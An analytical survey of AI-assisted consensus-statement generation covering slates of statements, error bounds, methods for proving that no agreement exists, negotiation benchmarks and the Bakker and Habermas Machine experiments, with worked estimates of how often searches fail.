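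Chooi and colleagues accept that people must see the distribution as fair, and suggest drawing a participant at random and asking the model to write from that person's perspective. This ties the distribution to the group, but compromises may be rare if each person's own statement favors one side. Because the guarantee compares a statement with what the generator tends to write, it can't show that everyone would have accepted a statement the generator almost never writes.

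### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single statement with a slate of *k* statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. The process uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how a given person would rate a given statement, as an endorsement predictor does. A generative query takes a set of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*th-highest rating among them is as high as possible.

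With 100 people and five statements, the process works as follows.

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among everyone still unassigned, is as high as possible.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

If the queries are perfect, the slate has a property called balanced justified representation. This means that if 20 or more people all rate their assigned statements below 6, there is no other statement that all of them would rate 6 or higher. The same holds for every other rating level.

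To see why, suppose such a group existed, and consider the round when the process assigned the group's first member. All 20 members were still available, so the process could have chosen a statement with 20 ratings of at least 6. The statement it chose must have scored at least as well, so everyone assigned to it, including that first member, rated it 6 or higher. That contradicts the assumption.

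A perfect generative query would also settle whether any single statement could win unanimous endorsement. It would find the statement whose lowest rating across the whole group is as high as possible, so it would return a unanimously endorsed statement if one existed. If that lowest rating fell short of the threshold, no statement could reach it. Fish and colleagues can't compute this query over all possible statements, so they approximate it with a language model.

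### When the best statement is only approximately the best

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, work out what happens to the guarantee when the queries make errors. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a group with 30% of the participants controls 30% of the words. Four numbers describe the errors:

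- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- γ is the fraction of the best statement's supporters that the generated statement is sure to have.
- δ is the number of rating points by which those supporters may fall short of the requested level.
- μ allows for models that write less than the word limit permits. The result only has to compete with statements up to a fraction μ of that limit.

With these errors, a group is guaranteed representation only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as before and every member would gain more than 2β + δ rating points from another statement. The predictor's error, β, is doubled because the predictor can underrate the better statement and overrate the assigned one. If γ = 0.8, μ = 0.9, β = 1 and δ = 0, a group that needed 20 members now needs 28, and each must stand to gain more than two points. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can reduce the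 loss below 2β + δ, and that for long slates the increase in group size is close to the smallest possible.

With even a small error of this kind, failing to find a consensus statement no longer proves that none exists. Suppose all five members of a group would endorse some statement. A query with γ = 0.8 may instead return one that only four endorse. A perfect query could also return a statement with four endorsements if unanimity were impossible, so the result doesn't show whether the search failed or no consensus statement exists.

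The errors Fish and colleagues measured are not negligible. Their predictor was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, so β, which covers the worst case, must be larger. It correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs with different ratings. They also had the model write compromise statements for 1,000 random groups of four people. In 79% of groups, according to the predictor, the best of four attempts satisfied the least satisfied member more than any participant's own statement did. In the remaining 21%, a participant had already written something at least as good by this measure.

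Representation is harder to guarantee when the generator reads only some of the opinions. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed to guarantee representation can grow exponentially with the population. In their constructed examples, every subset has a statement that suits its members perfectly and nobody else, so the generator returns these statements instead of ones with broad support. They consider this implausible for real opinions. If preferences have limited complexity, in a precise mathematical sense, random samples of a fixed size are enough.

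### What a set of statements can report

Fish and colleagues tested their process on abortion, a topic on which a single statement is unlikely to satisfy everyone. They collected the views of 100 US residents in August 2024 and generated five statements: three clearly in favour of abortion rights, one clearly against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view.

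The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". Five statements written directly by GPT-4o, without the process, did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The matching inflates both sets of results because it uses the same ratings that measure success.

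Across all ten statements, the median rating was only "moderately". People therefore felt well represented by one statement and cared much less for the others, which is why a slate makes sense when no single statement is acceptable to the group. A slate gives decision-makers the main positions, each in a form that its supporters recognise. A report of only "no consensus" would omit these positions, and a compromise text that nobody likes may mislead decision-makers.

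A slate can also mislead by hiding how many people hold each view. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone but suggest an even split, so their rule gives the majority nine-tenths of the space. They compared their system with four simpler methods on drug reviews and a Polis consultation about a city. A language model gave its slates average ratings of 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6, against 2.54 to 3.28 for the alternatives, but these ratings don't show how the people themselves would have responded.

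Fish and colleagues recommend checking a slate with real votes before relying on it for an important decision. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a large group the slate had neglected. The same vote could uncover a missed consensus, since a participant's statement might meet the endorsement threshold.

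A system that can return a slate still needs to look for a single statement, because any group will look divided if the system always writes five. It could instead try slates of increasing size and report the smallest slate in which everyone endorses at least one statement. A failed search can make the reported slate larger than necessary, so when the system reports two statements, one might have been enough. Only rating errors can make the reported slate too small.

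## Showing that no acceptable statement exists

Let *A*ᵢ be the set of statements that meet the content requirement and that person *i* would endorse. Under unanimity, an acceptable statement must belong to every *A*ᵢ, so proving that no acceptable statement exists requires showing that these sets have no member in common.

Two people can be enough to show that no acceptable statement exists. If no statement belongs to both *A*₁ and *A*₂, no group containing persons 1 and 2 has a unanimous statement, whatever the other members think.

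### Conflicting subgroups

*AI Techniques for Software Requirements Prioritization* (2021) describes three users who say when they want certain software features released. User 1 wants feature 5 in the second release or later, while users 2 and 3 want it in the first. User 1 also wants feature 3 by the second release, while user 3 wants it in the third. No plan can satisfy user 1 together with either of the others, and the planner can see this without listing the possible plans. Planners call incompatible preferences like these a conflict set, and can show them to the users to start a discussion.

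One person's wishes can also be enough to create a conflict. In the same example, user 1's wishes violate the project's constraints. A consensus generator faces the same kind of conflict when one participant would reject every statement that meets the content requirement.

In the 100-unit example, each preference is a rule that covers every possible plan, and rules could cover every possible free-text statement in the same way. Suppose one person refuses any statement that allows smoking in the home, another refuses any statement that restricts it, and the content requirement demands one or the other. Then no acceptable statement exists, and no search is needed to show this. But the rules have to describe how people would really respond, which the written opinions in the smoking example did not.

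### Finding the people who conflict

In a large group, nobody knows in advance which members are incompatible. QuickXPlain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can find them with relatively few checks. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) proves that it works for any property that a set keeps when it grows. Under unanimity, having no acceptable statement is such a property, because adding people can't create agreement.

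Suppose that persons 3 and 6 in a group of eight are incompatible and that there is no other conflict.

1. Check whether all eight share an acceptable statement. They don't, so there is a conflict to find.
2. Check persons 1 to 4. They do share one, so the conflict involves somebody from 5 to 8.
3. Add persons 5 and 6 to the first four. The conflict appears, so persons 7 and 8 are irrelevant. It disappears without person 6 and remains without person 5, so person 6 is part of it.
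4. Keep person 6 and search persons 1 to 4 in the same way. This leaves person 3.

The whole procedure takes nine checks, which is no fewer than removing people one at a time, but in larger groups it can take far fewer. *Direct computation of diagnoses for ontology debugging* (2012) gives a worst case for this kind of search on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) checks, where *m* is the size of the group and *k* the size of the conflict. For a conflict between two people in a group of 100, that is about 11 checks, up to a constant factor, compared with 100 for removing people one at a time.

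QuickXPlain finds a set of people who cannot all agree but could if any one of them were removed. This is not necessarily the smallest such set. If two people are incompatible and three others conflict only as a trio, the algorithm may return the trio. In a group of five, it is simpler to check all ten pairs, then all ten trios.

The bigger difficulty is checking whether a given subgroup has the property. Rodler assumes a "sound and complete oracle", which always gets this right. A consensus generator can't do this, because when it finds no statement for a subgroup, either none exists or the search failed. An endorsement predictor could be used instead of asking people, but any wrong answer could send the search to the wrong subgroup.

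Working with pairs still helps, because two people can read 30 statements written only for them, or talk to each other, which is hard to arrange for every member of a large group. If the generator quickly finds an acceptable statement for nearly every pair but repeatedly fails with one pair, that is better evidence of a real conflict than a failure with the whole group.

### Supermajorities

A statement can still reach a supermajority when a group contains an incompatible pair, because it can pass without the support of one member. Suppose a statement needs endorsement from 80% of a group of ten, so it can pass with up to two dissenters. If one person conflicts with each of the other nine, leaving that person out may resolve every conflict. But if six people form three incompatible pairs, any statement loses at least one person from each pair, so at least three people dissent and no statement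 can pass.

A hitting set is a set of people that includes at least one member of every conflict. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023), a paper on solving systems of constraints, sets out the standard result that the minimal sets whose removal restores consistency are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. So a supermajority is impossible if and only if the smallest hitting set is larger than the number of dissenters the threshold allows.

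Counting separate conflicts, those with no people in common, is a quick way to show that a hitting set must be large, but it can understate the size. If three people are all incompatible with one another, the count is only one because any two pairs share a person, yet two of the three must dissent. A proof also needs more separate conflicts as the group grows. Ruling out 75% support among 100 people by counting pairs requires 26 separate pairs, or 52 people.

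### Helly's theorem

Checking pairs isn't always enough, because three or more people may have no statement they all accept even when every two of them share one. Helly's theorem limits how many people must be checked together to find such a conflict, provided that positions are points in a space with few dimensions and each person's set of acceptable positions is convex. A set is convex if someone who accepts two positions also accepts every compromise on the straight line between them.

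For *n* convex sets in *d* dimensions, with *n* greater than *d*, the theorem is:

if every *d* + 1 of the sets share a point, then all *n* sets share a point.

It follows that if the whole group has no acceptable position, some subgroup of at most *d* + 1 people already has none.

In the 100-unit example, a split is a single number, so *d* is 1 and two people are enough to show the conflict. Two would still be enough if there were 50 more people, each with an acceptable range. If the highest minimum is above the lowest maximum, the two people with those limits have no acceptable split in common. Otherwise, everyone accepts any split between the two figures.

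When a choice has two dimensions, three people may have no acceptable option in common even though any two of them do. Suppose a town has 100 units to divide among parks, libraries and roads. Any two amounts determine the third, so the budget has two dimensions. One resident accepts any budget with at least 40 units for parks, another needs 40 for libraries, and a third needs 40 for roads. The budget can meet any two of these demands, which total 80 units, but not all three, which total 120.

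| Parks | Libraries | Roads | Who accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | Parks and libraries residents |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | Parks and roads residents |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | Libraries and roads residents |
| 34 | 33 | 33 | Nobody |

The possible budgets can be drawn as a triangle in which each corner represents giving all the money to one service. The budgets each resident accepts form a smaller triangle at one corner. Any two of the smaller triangles overlap near the middle of a side, but no point lies in all three, because the three demands add up to 120.

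With more services, the smallest set of residents who can't all agree can be the whole group. If ten residents each want at least 11 units for a different service, any nine of them can agree because their demands add up to 99, but all ten can't because their demands add up to 110.

### Agreeable societies

*Voting in agreeable societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) applies Helly's theorem to approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable. It also derives results from weaker agreement in small subgroups. For example, if positions lie on a line, each voter accepts an interval, and in every group of three voters at least two share an acceptable position, then some position is acceptable to at least half of all voters.

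In their example, a street has 14 restaurants and every resident eats only at the nearest five. Any three residents have 15 choices between them, so two of them must share a restaurant. Some restaurant therefore serves at least half the residents.

The proof uses the same two people as before. If the highest minimum, *x*, is above the lowest maximum, *y*, the ranges of the two people who set these limits don't overlap. Everyone else's range must overlap with one of theirs, and so must include *x* or *y*. One of these two positions therefore has the support of at least half the group.

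More generally, if every set of *m* voters includes *k* who share a position on the line, then at least a fraction (*k* − 1)/(*m* − 1) of all voters share a position. Berg and colleagues also prove a sharper version and results for more dimensions. The table shows what these results imply for 100 people.

| Who shares a position | Guaranteed support, one dimension | Two dimensions, each issue judged separately | Two dimensions, any convex sets |
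| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some 2 of every 3 people | 50 | At most about 38 | No fixed share |
| Some 3 of every 4 people | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| Some 9 of every 10 people | 99 | 99 | 34 |

In the middle column, each person has an acceptable range on each issue and never trades one issue against another. Under that condition, if every pair of people can agree, everyone can again agree together, however many issues there are. The parks example doesn't meet the condition, because more money for one service leaves less for the others. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the figures in the last column are probably lower than they need to be.

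The results also imply that if no position on a line has the support of half the group, the group includes three people, no two of whom accept any of the same positions. Finding three such people is evidence that a majority is impossible, but it isn't proof, because in a group of 100 the other 97 might all agree.

### Applying geometry to text

Statements in ordinary language have no set number of dimensions. Berg and colleagues mention a dating website that claimed to match people on up to 29. With 29 dimensions, Helly's theorem requires checking subgroups of 30, so it doesn't help with a group of five. Embeddings turn texts into points, but the point halfway between two statements may not correspond to any sentence, let alone a compromise.

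Convexity can fail too. Someone might accept a new hospital in either of two towns but not in a field halfway between them. Then, even in one dimension, an option acceptable to all may not exist just because every two people share one. Suppose there are three options in a row, and one person accepts options 1 and 2, another accepts 2 and 3, and a third accepts 1 and 3. Every two people share an option, but no option suits all three. Berg and colleagues leave open what happens when people's acceptable sets come in two pieces. They also warn that, with more than one dimension, results about all possible positions don't carry over easily to a fixed list of candidates.

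These problems weaken only one direction of the argument. An incompatible pair proves that unanimity is impossible, whether or not anyone's acceptable set is convex. Convexity matters when concluding that a group must have an acceptable statement because all its small subgroups do. For free text, Helly's theorem is therefore a safer reason to check small subgroups first than to stop after finding them compatible.

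False demands are a more serious threat to an impossibility proof. If A would settle for 50 units but asks for 60 to get a better deal, the sets of acceptable splits appear not to overlap when they do. In their work on collective consent, Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully and leave the effect of incentives to later research. A system that announces "no consensus" whenever stated demands conflict would let people block a result they dislike. Confidential questions may help, but only if the answers don't affect the terms people end up with.

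### Adding a second issue

Negotiators use the term "zone of possible agreement" for the outcomes that every party prefers to no deal. The 100-unit example has no such zone, because A needs at least 60 units and B needs at least 50. The deal could also have B take over a chore that A would otherwise have to do. A would gain 15 units by avoiding it, and B would lose only 3 by doing it.

If B does the chore, A needs only 45 units and B needs 53, which leaves up to 47 for A. Any split that gives A between 45 and 47 units is now acceptable to both. A and B still want as much as before, but the trade creates 12 units of value, enough to cover the 10-unit gap between their demands.

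A system should therefore report that the 100 units have no acceptable division, not that A and B can't agree.

Adding an issue can remove an acceptable statement only if the group has to settle the new issue too, because people who agree on the first issue may disagree about the second. The group must also have the authority to decide the new issue. A citizens' assembly on the voting age can't offer its members lower taxes in return for their support. Many people would also object to trading a moral conviction for a concession on another issue.

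### Failed talks where a deal existed

Economists have measured how often negotiations fail even though a deal was possible, and some of these failures are unavoidable. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can produce a trade in every case where both sides could gain, if neither side knows the other's limit and neither can be sure that a deal exists. Each side has an incentive to exaggerate, and sometimes the exaggerations rule out a deal.

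Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale market. Each car first goes through an auction, and if the auction price falls short of the seller's secret minimum, the highest bidder and the seller exchange offers. Larsen used the auction bids to estimate what buyers would pay, and sellers' responses to the auction price to bound what they would accept. A seller who takes a price must value the car at no more than that price, and one who walks away must value it at no less.

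When the seller was a car dealer, 35.4% of negotiations failed. In 48.5% to 63.6% of these failures (17.2% to 22.5% of all dealer negotiations), the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. For cars sold by leasing companies and other large institutions, this was true of 58.2% to 68.7% of failures. The best procedure that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows would have raised the dealers' success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points, so hidden information alone doesn't explain the result.

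So even when two professionals had only a price to settle, a failed negotiation was roughly as likely to be a missed deal as a genuine impossibility. The dealers found a deal in about 74% to 79% of the cases where one existed, but deals existed so often that the misses still made up about half of all failures. These figures don't transfer directly to consensus statements. Car dealers gain from holding out for a better price, while a participant who endorses a statement about the voting age usually has less to gain from bluffing. But an acceptable price is much easier to find than an acceptable text.

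### Groups with a known answer

A search is easier to judge when someone knows in advance whether an acceptable outcome exists. Researchers have published tests that meet this condition for negotiations over prices and fixed options, and have compared the success of different human mediators. The tests described below for free-text statements are still proposals.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had language models play six parties negotiating five issues in a building project, with 720 possible deals. Each party had a secret score for every option and a minimum total it would accept. The researchers knew all the scores, so they could check every deal. They found that about 55 satisfied at least five parties, including the two whose consent was essential.

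GPT-4, the best model tested, ended with such a deal in 81% of games with the best set of instructions, and in as few as 15% with others. With the best instructions, the deal satisfied all six parties in 33% of games. A deal that suited everyone therefore existed, so the other 67% were failed searches by that standard.

In every game with the best instructions, the leading party at some point proposed a deal acceptable to at least five parties. In 19% of these games, it had moved to an unacceptable deal by the end. A rule that stopped at the first acceptable deal, or returned to the best earlier one, would have avoided those failures.

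*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) reports that a baseline in which the parties did not communicate performed equally well. This casts doubt on the game as a test of negotiating skill. It is still useful as a test of search, because the researchers know which deals are acceptable regardless of how a system finds them.

Newer models do much better in simpler settings. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate a price with a simulated buyer or seller. Each model played 1,200 games where a deal was possible and 600 where none was. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a deal in 99.3% of the games where one was possible, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did so in 52.2%. In the games where no deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to one, and the other did so in about one game in 600.

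The meaning of a "no deal" outcome therefore depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal in about 1,170 games, and a deal was possible in about half of them. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in about 608 games, and a deal was possible in only about eight. When Opus, the better searcher, finds no deal, that is good evidence that none existed, at least in games like these.

But the task was easy. A fixed rule, which gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer, reached a deal in 99.9% of the cases where one was possible and in none where it was impossible. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents in supply-chain bargaining reached agreement in 98.9% of cases where a rational benchmark always agreed. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark, so a strict limit on rounds would have turned some of those agreements into failures.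 In both tests the parties had fixed numerical limits, which people reading a statement don't have.

Researchers could build a similar test for free text by asking several thousand people to write their opinions and then rate a set of existing statements. They could form groups whose members wrote conflicting opinions but all endorsed the same statement. The system would receive only the opinions, and the researchers would count how often everyone in a group endorsed the system's statement. At the end, the researchers should show each group the statement its members had all endorsed earlier, to check that they all still endorse it.

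Simulated participants would be cheaper, but they may agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), a reasoning version of a DeepSeek model produced full consensus in 96% of simulated groups. A system tested on such participants would appear better at finding acceptable statements than it is. The task had right and wrong answers, so the amount of overstated consensus may differ for political opinions.

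### Comparing independent searches

When one search fails and another succeeds with the same group, the failure can't have been a genuine impossibility. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, compared human mediators who handled used-car negotiations by phone. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones. If the low performers closed 50 of 100 deals, the high performers would close 61 of 100 comparable ones, so at least 11 of the low performers' 50 failures were avoidable. The better mediators helped people agree faster and did not push them to keep talking, which suggests that the low performers would not have matched them just by adding more rounds.

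The overlap between two generators' successes also gives a rough estimate of how many solutions both have missed. Suppose generator 1 finds a unanimous statement for 40 of 100 groups, generator 2 finds one for 35, and 28 groups are solved by both. Generator 2 has then solved 28 of generator 1's 40 groups, or 70%. If it also solves 70% of all the groups that have an acceptable statement, there are 35/0.7 = 50 such groups. Together the two generators have solved 47, so they have missed about three.

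Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that, among groups that have an acceptable statement, the two generators succeed independently. Language models that behave similarly violate this assumption. If two copies of one generator both found acceptable statements for the same 40 groups and failed with the rest, the formula would give an estimate of zero missed groups. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

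Repeated failure is more informative when the searches work differently. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a generator that builds a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using prompts that each consider a single participant's opinion. A study could compare this generator with a system that selects among complete drafts and with a human mediator. Chooi and colleagues compared several methods on simulated voters, but they measured closeness to the proportional veto core, so their results don't show how often one method finds an endorsed statement that another misses.

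### What dissenters ask for

After a failed vote, the system could ask each dissenter for the smallest change that would win their endorsement, then put the changed statement to everyone. If everyone else still endorses it, the group has its consensus. If someone withdraws their endorsement, the system has identified two people and the clause on which they differ, which is much more useful than another rejection. If a dissenter says that no change would help, that person alone may make consensus impossible, but the system should still test this with a statement written only for them.

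Planning software already does part of this with formal preferences. *Group Recommendation Techniques for Feature Modeling and Configuration* (2021) describes a method that finds the minimal sets of changes that would make a group's preferences consistent with a product's constraints. It then recommends the set that minimizes the largest number of changes any one member must make. For example, it would recommend a set that requires one change from each of three people over a set that requires three changes from one person.

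Free-text answers may be strategic or wrong. People can ask for more than they need, and they may reject the revised statement even when it includes what they requested, so only the new ratings can show whether the change worked.

### Who dissents each time

Looking at who rejects which statements can also help explain a failure. If the same person rejects every statement while the others agree, there may be no statement that person would accept, or the generator may never have written one close to their view. Writing a few statements mainly for that person would help show which explanation is right.

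Consensus can be impossible even when the dissenters change from one statement to the next and everyone accepts at least one statement. In the parks example, each of the three budgets with two shares of 40 has a different dissenter, but no budget can satisfy all three residents.

The number of near misses helps distinguish bad luck from a conflict of this kind. Suppose each of five people endorses 80% of the statements, independently of the others. Each statement then has a 33% chance of unanimous support, and the chance that 16 statements all fail is 0.2%. If 16 do fail, the endorsements probably aren't independent, and the statements may be gaining one person's support while losing another's. The conflict could be genuine, or the generator may keep making the same unnecessary trade-off.

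Experiments that collect everyone's ratings of every statement already have the data for this test. Researchers could also list the pairs of participants who have never endorsed the same statement and have the generator write new statements for each pair. In the parks example, every pair would have a statement both people accept, so researchers would need to check trios as well.

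## Failure rates in AI-mediated groups and public consultations

Bakker and colleagues (2022) made the earliest direct measurement of how often a consensus generator fails with human groups. They used Chinchilla, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the failure rates are not a good estimate for a system built today. But four generators wrote statements for the same groups, so some of the failures can be traced to the search.

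### Four generators and the same groups

Groups of four or five UK participants first rated a position statement, such as "The government should increase taxes on the rich". They then wrote their opinions and rated eight consensus statements, two from each of four generators. The best generator was a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla that wrote 16 candidates and kept the one with the highest average predicted agreement. The other three were the same fine-tuned model writing only one candidate, the original Chinchilla with worked examples in its instructions, and the original Chinchilla without them.

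Bakker and colleagues excluded about half of the rounds because everyone in them was already on the same side of the position statement. In the remaining rounds, they counted how often at least one of a generator's two statements won unanimous support.

| Generator | Rounds with unanimous support | 95% interval | Statements less divisive than the position statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 | 40.8% | 35.4–46.2% | 65.6% |
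| Fine-tuned, single sample | 31.9% | 26.8–36.9% | 58.8% |
| Original model, with examples | 31.6% | 26.4–36.6% | 53.1% |
| Original model, without examples | 33.8% | 28.7–39.2% | 54.6% |

The best generator therefore failed in 59.2% of the divided rounds. Fine-tuning without selection did not increase unanimity, even though participants agreed more strongly, on average, with the fine-tuned model's statements than with the original model's. Agreement can grow stronger among most of the group without reducing the number of dissenters.

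### A lower bound on failed searches

The best generator succeeded in 40.8% of rounds and the single-sample generator in 31.9%. They can't both have succeeded in more than 31.9% of rounds, so the best generator must have succeeded alone in at least

40.8% − 31.9% = 8.9%.

In those rounds, an acceptable statement existed but the single-sample generator did not find it. That generator failed in 68.1% of rounds, so at least 13% (8.9/68.1) of its failures were failed searches. The same calculation gives 13% for the original model with examples and 11% without them.

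The true share could be much higher. If the two fine-tuned generators never succeeded in the same round, the better one would have succeeded in 40.8/68.1, or 60%, of the rounds where the other failed. The share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%, depending on how often both succeeded in the same round, which can't be worked out from the published totals. Rounds where both generators failed may also have been failed searches.

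The results don't show that any of the best generator's failures were avoidable, because the weaker generators may have succeeded only in rounds where it did too. They may also have succeeded in many of the rounds where it failed. Bakker and colleagues had the ratings to calculate the share of rounds in which at least one of the eight statements won unanimous support, but that figure is missing.

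Sampling error also makes this minimum less certain. The reported intervals are about as wide as 320 rounds would produce. If those rounds were independent, the 8.9-point gap has a margin of error of about three points if the single-sample generator succeeded only in rounds where the best one did, and about seven points if their successes were unrelated. In the second case, the gap could be as small as 1.5 points, or 2% of the single-sample generator's failures. So 13% is the best estimate of the minimum, but the true minimum could be lower.

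### An estimate of the hit rate

The single-sample generator showed people its statements without any selection, so its results contain information about the hit rate, the chance that one fresh candidate is acceptable. If that chance was the same in every round, and the two statements succeeded or failed independently, it was

1 − √(1 − 0.319) = 17.5%.

At this rate, a batch of 16 candidates would include an acceptable one 95% of the time. Yet the best generator, which picked its two statements from batches of 16, succeeded in 41% of rounds.

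The gap has two possible explanations. The endorsement predictor may have discarded acceptable candidates in most rounds, which would make these failed searches. Or the hit rate may have varied widely between rounds, with acceptable statements common in some and rare or absent in others, so that even a perfect predictor would often have had none to choose. The hit rate can't have varied so much that both single samples always passed or failed together, because selection then couldn't have raised the success rate, and it did.

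The ratings could help separate these explanations. With a constant hit rate of 17.5%, both single samples would pass in about 3% of rounds and exactly one would pass in 29%. If both passed in much more than 3% of rounds, the hit rate must have varied between rounds. Some of the failures attributed to the predictor would then be better explained by the generator, or by groups with no acceptable statement.

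### How the count could be wrong

Bakker and colleagues describe unanimous support as everyone at least somewhat agreeing, but their formula for consent is

number who agree / (number who agree + number who disagree).

The formula leaves out neutral ratings, so a group with one person who agrees and four who are neutral would score 100%. If the formula decided which rounds counted as unanimous, the success rates are too high. About 5% of the ratings of position statements were neutral. If neutral ratings were equally rare for consensus statements, about 23% of groups of five would include at least one for any given statement.

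How the researchers treated unreliable raters could also push the rates up. Everyone rated each statement twice, and the researchers set a minimum for how well the two ratings had to match. Only 1,164 of the 1,687 participants in the evaluations, or 69%, met it. If the unanimity count ignored the others, a group of five needed the support of only three or four members on average.

The experiment's design probably also made the best generator look worse. For some statements in the main evaluation, the researchers deliberately withheld one or two members' opinions from the model. Those members rated the resulting statements 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale (interval 0.21 to 0.73). A generator that received every opinion would presumably have lost fewer members' support, so withholding opinions may have caused some of the failures.

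The effect of rating noise is harder to determine. If a group's only dissenter endorses one statement in 20 by mistake, at least one of a generator's two statements will pass by error about 10% of the time. Such errors would inflate every generator's success rate but wouldn't by themselves create a gap between generators. The lower bound is therefore less sensitive to noise than the 40.8% figure.

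In a separate evaluation, Bakker and colleagues also compared the best generator with the participants' own opinions. Groups of four rated three generated statements alongside the opinions that other members had written. Participants preferred their favourite generated statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% on topics unlike those in the training data. The opinions did well given that nobody had written them as compromises. Adding them to the candidates would require no extra writing and might occasionally rescue a failed round. However, Bakker and colleagues compared preferences person by person, so the result does not show how many groups would have united behind a member's opinion.

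### The Habermas Machine's preference results

The Habermas Machine's main results measure which of two statements people prefer. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six, trained one member of each group to mediate, and paid that person a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other five members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

Participants often preferred a statement that an amateur had written in a few minutes, so the machine's statement was frequently not the best one available. But a ranking doesn't show whether people would accept either statement.

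Participants also rated their endorsement of the statements. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 36% higher for the machine's statements than for the human mediator's (odds ratio 1.36). If 80% of participants would endorse a typical human-written statement, the odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.36 raises endorsement to about 84.5%. For five people who decide independently, the chance of unanimity would rise from 33% to 43%. A modest improvement in individual endorsement could therefore prevent a fair number of failures, although the 80% is an assumption.

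The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105. The advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length.

### What critiques added

Across three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants and 1,047 rounds, people preferred the statement revised after their critiques over the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came later and they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a control experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them for only some of the statements it wrote next. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others, again after controlling for length.

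With the same group and the same question, more information led to better statements, which is good evidence that the first phase had not exhausted the possibilities. The revised statements also gave more weight to the minority. On a measure of where each text stood between the two sides, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques. Unanimity requires winning over dissenters, so this change was in the right direction. The comparison can't establish how many dissenters moved from rejection to endorsement.

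### The missing unanimity rate

In the first set of groups in these experiments, the share in which all members took the same side of the original question rose from 22.8% before the deliberation to 38.6% afterwards, leaving 61.4% divided. These figures do not measure how often groups reached consensus on a statement. A divided group can still endorse a statement together, for example one that proposes a compromise, and members who take the same side can disagree about the wording.

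The rise also reflects people changing their minds, which is different from a successful search for a statement they already agreed with. When 75 other groups rated one another's opinions without any group statement, their level of agreement did not change. Something about the mediated process changed people's views, and it may have led them to accept statements they would have refused an hour earlier.

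Tessler and colleagues don't give the share of rounds in which every member endorsed the winning statement in their main results, so there is no newer figure to compare directly with the 40.8% from 2022. The ratings needed to calculate that share are public. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 follow-up that the questions and collected data are available online, and a short guide, *Habermas Machine Dataset*, lists files with comparisons of candidate statements, final preferences, position ratings and survey answers. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* used individual agreement ratings from the experiment, for about 70 group statements on each of eight topics, but analysed them person by person.

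Someone with the ratings could sort the divided rounds into three kinds:

- everyone endorsed the winner;
- someone rejected the winner, but everyone endorsed another statement that the group had rated;
- no statement had everyone's endorsement.

Counting cases of the second kind would directly measure failed searches, because the group saw an acceptable statement but the voting rule did not select it. This count would be stronger evidence than the bound from the 2022 totals because it needs no assumption about overlap. Cases of the third kind would remain ambiguous.

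Dropouts would make failures harder to count. *Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which participant 1 stopped taking part during the second phase. Everyone who remained could then support the revised statement even if the dissenter would not have. A careful analysis would use only rounds in which all members rated every statement.

### The citizens' assembly and an online successor

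Tessler and colleagues also tried the machine with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could report results by topic. Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments.

Opinion on the questions themselves moved unevenly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, a change that was not statistically significant. Organisers need to hear negative findings like the Brexit result, but it does not show whether the groups accepted the statements written about Brexit.

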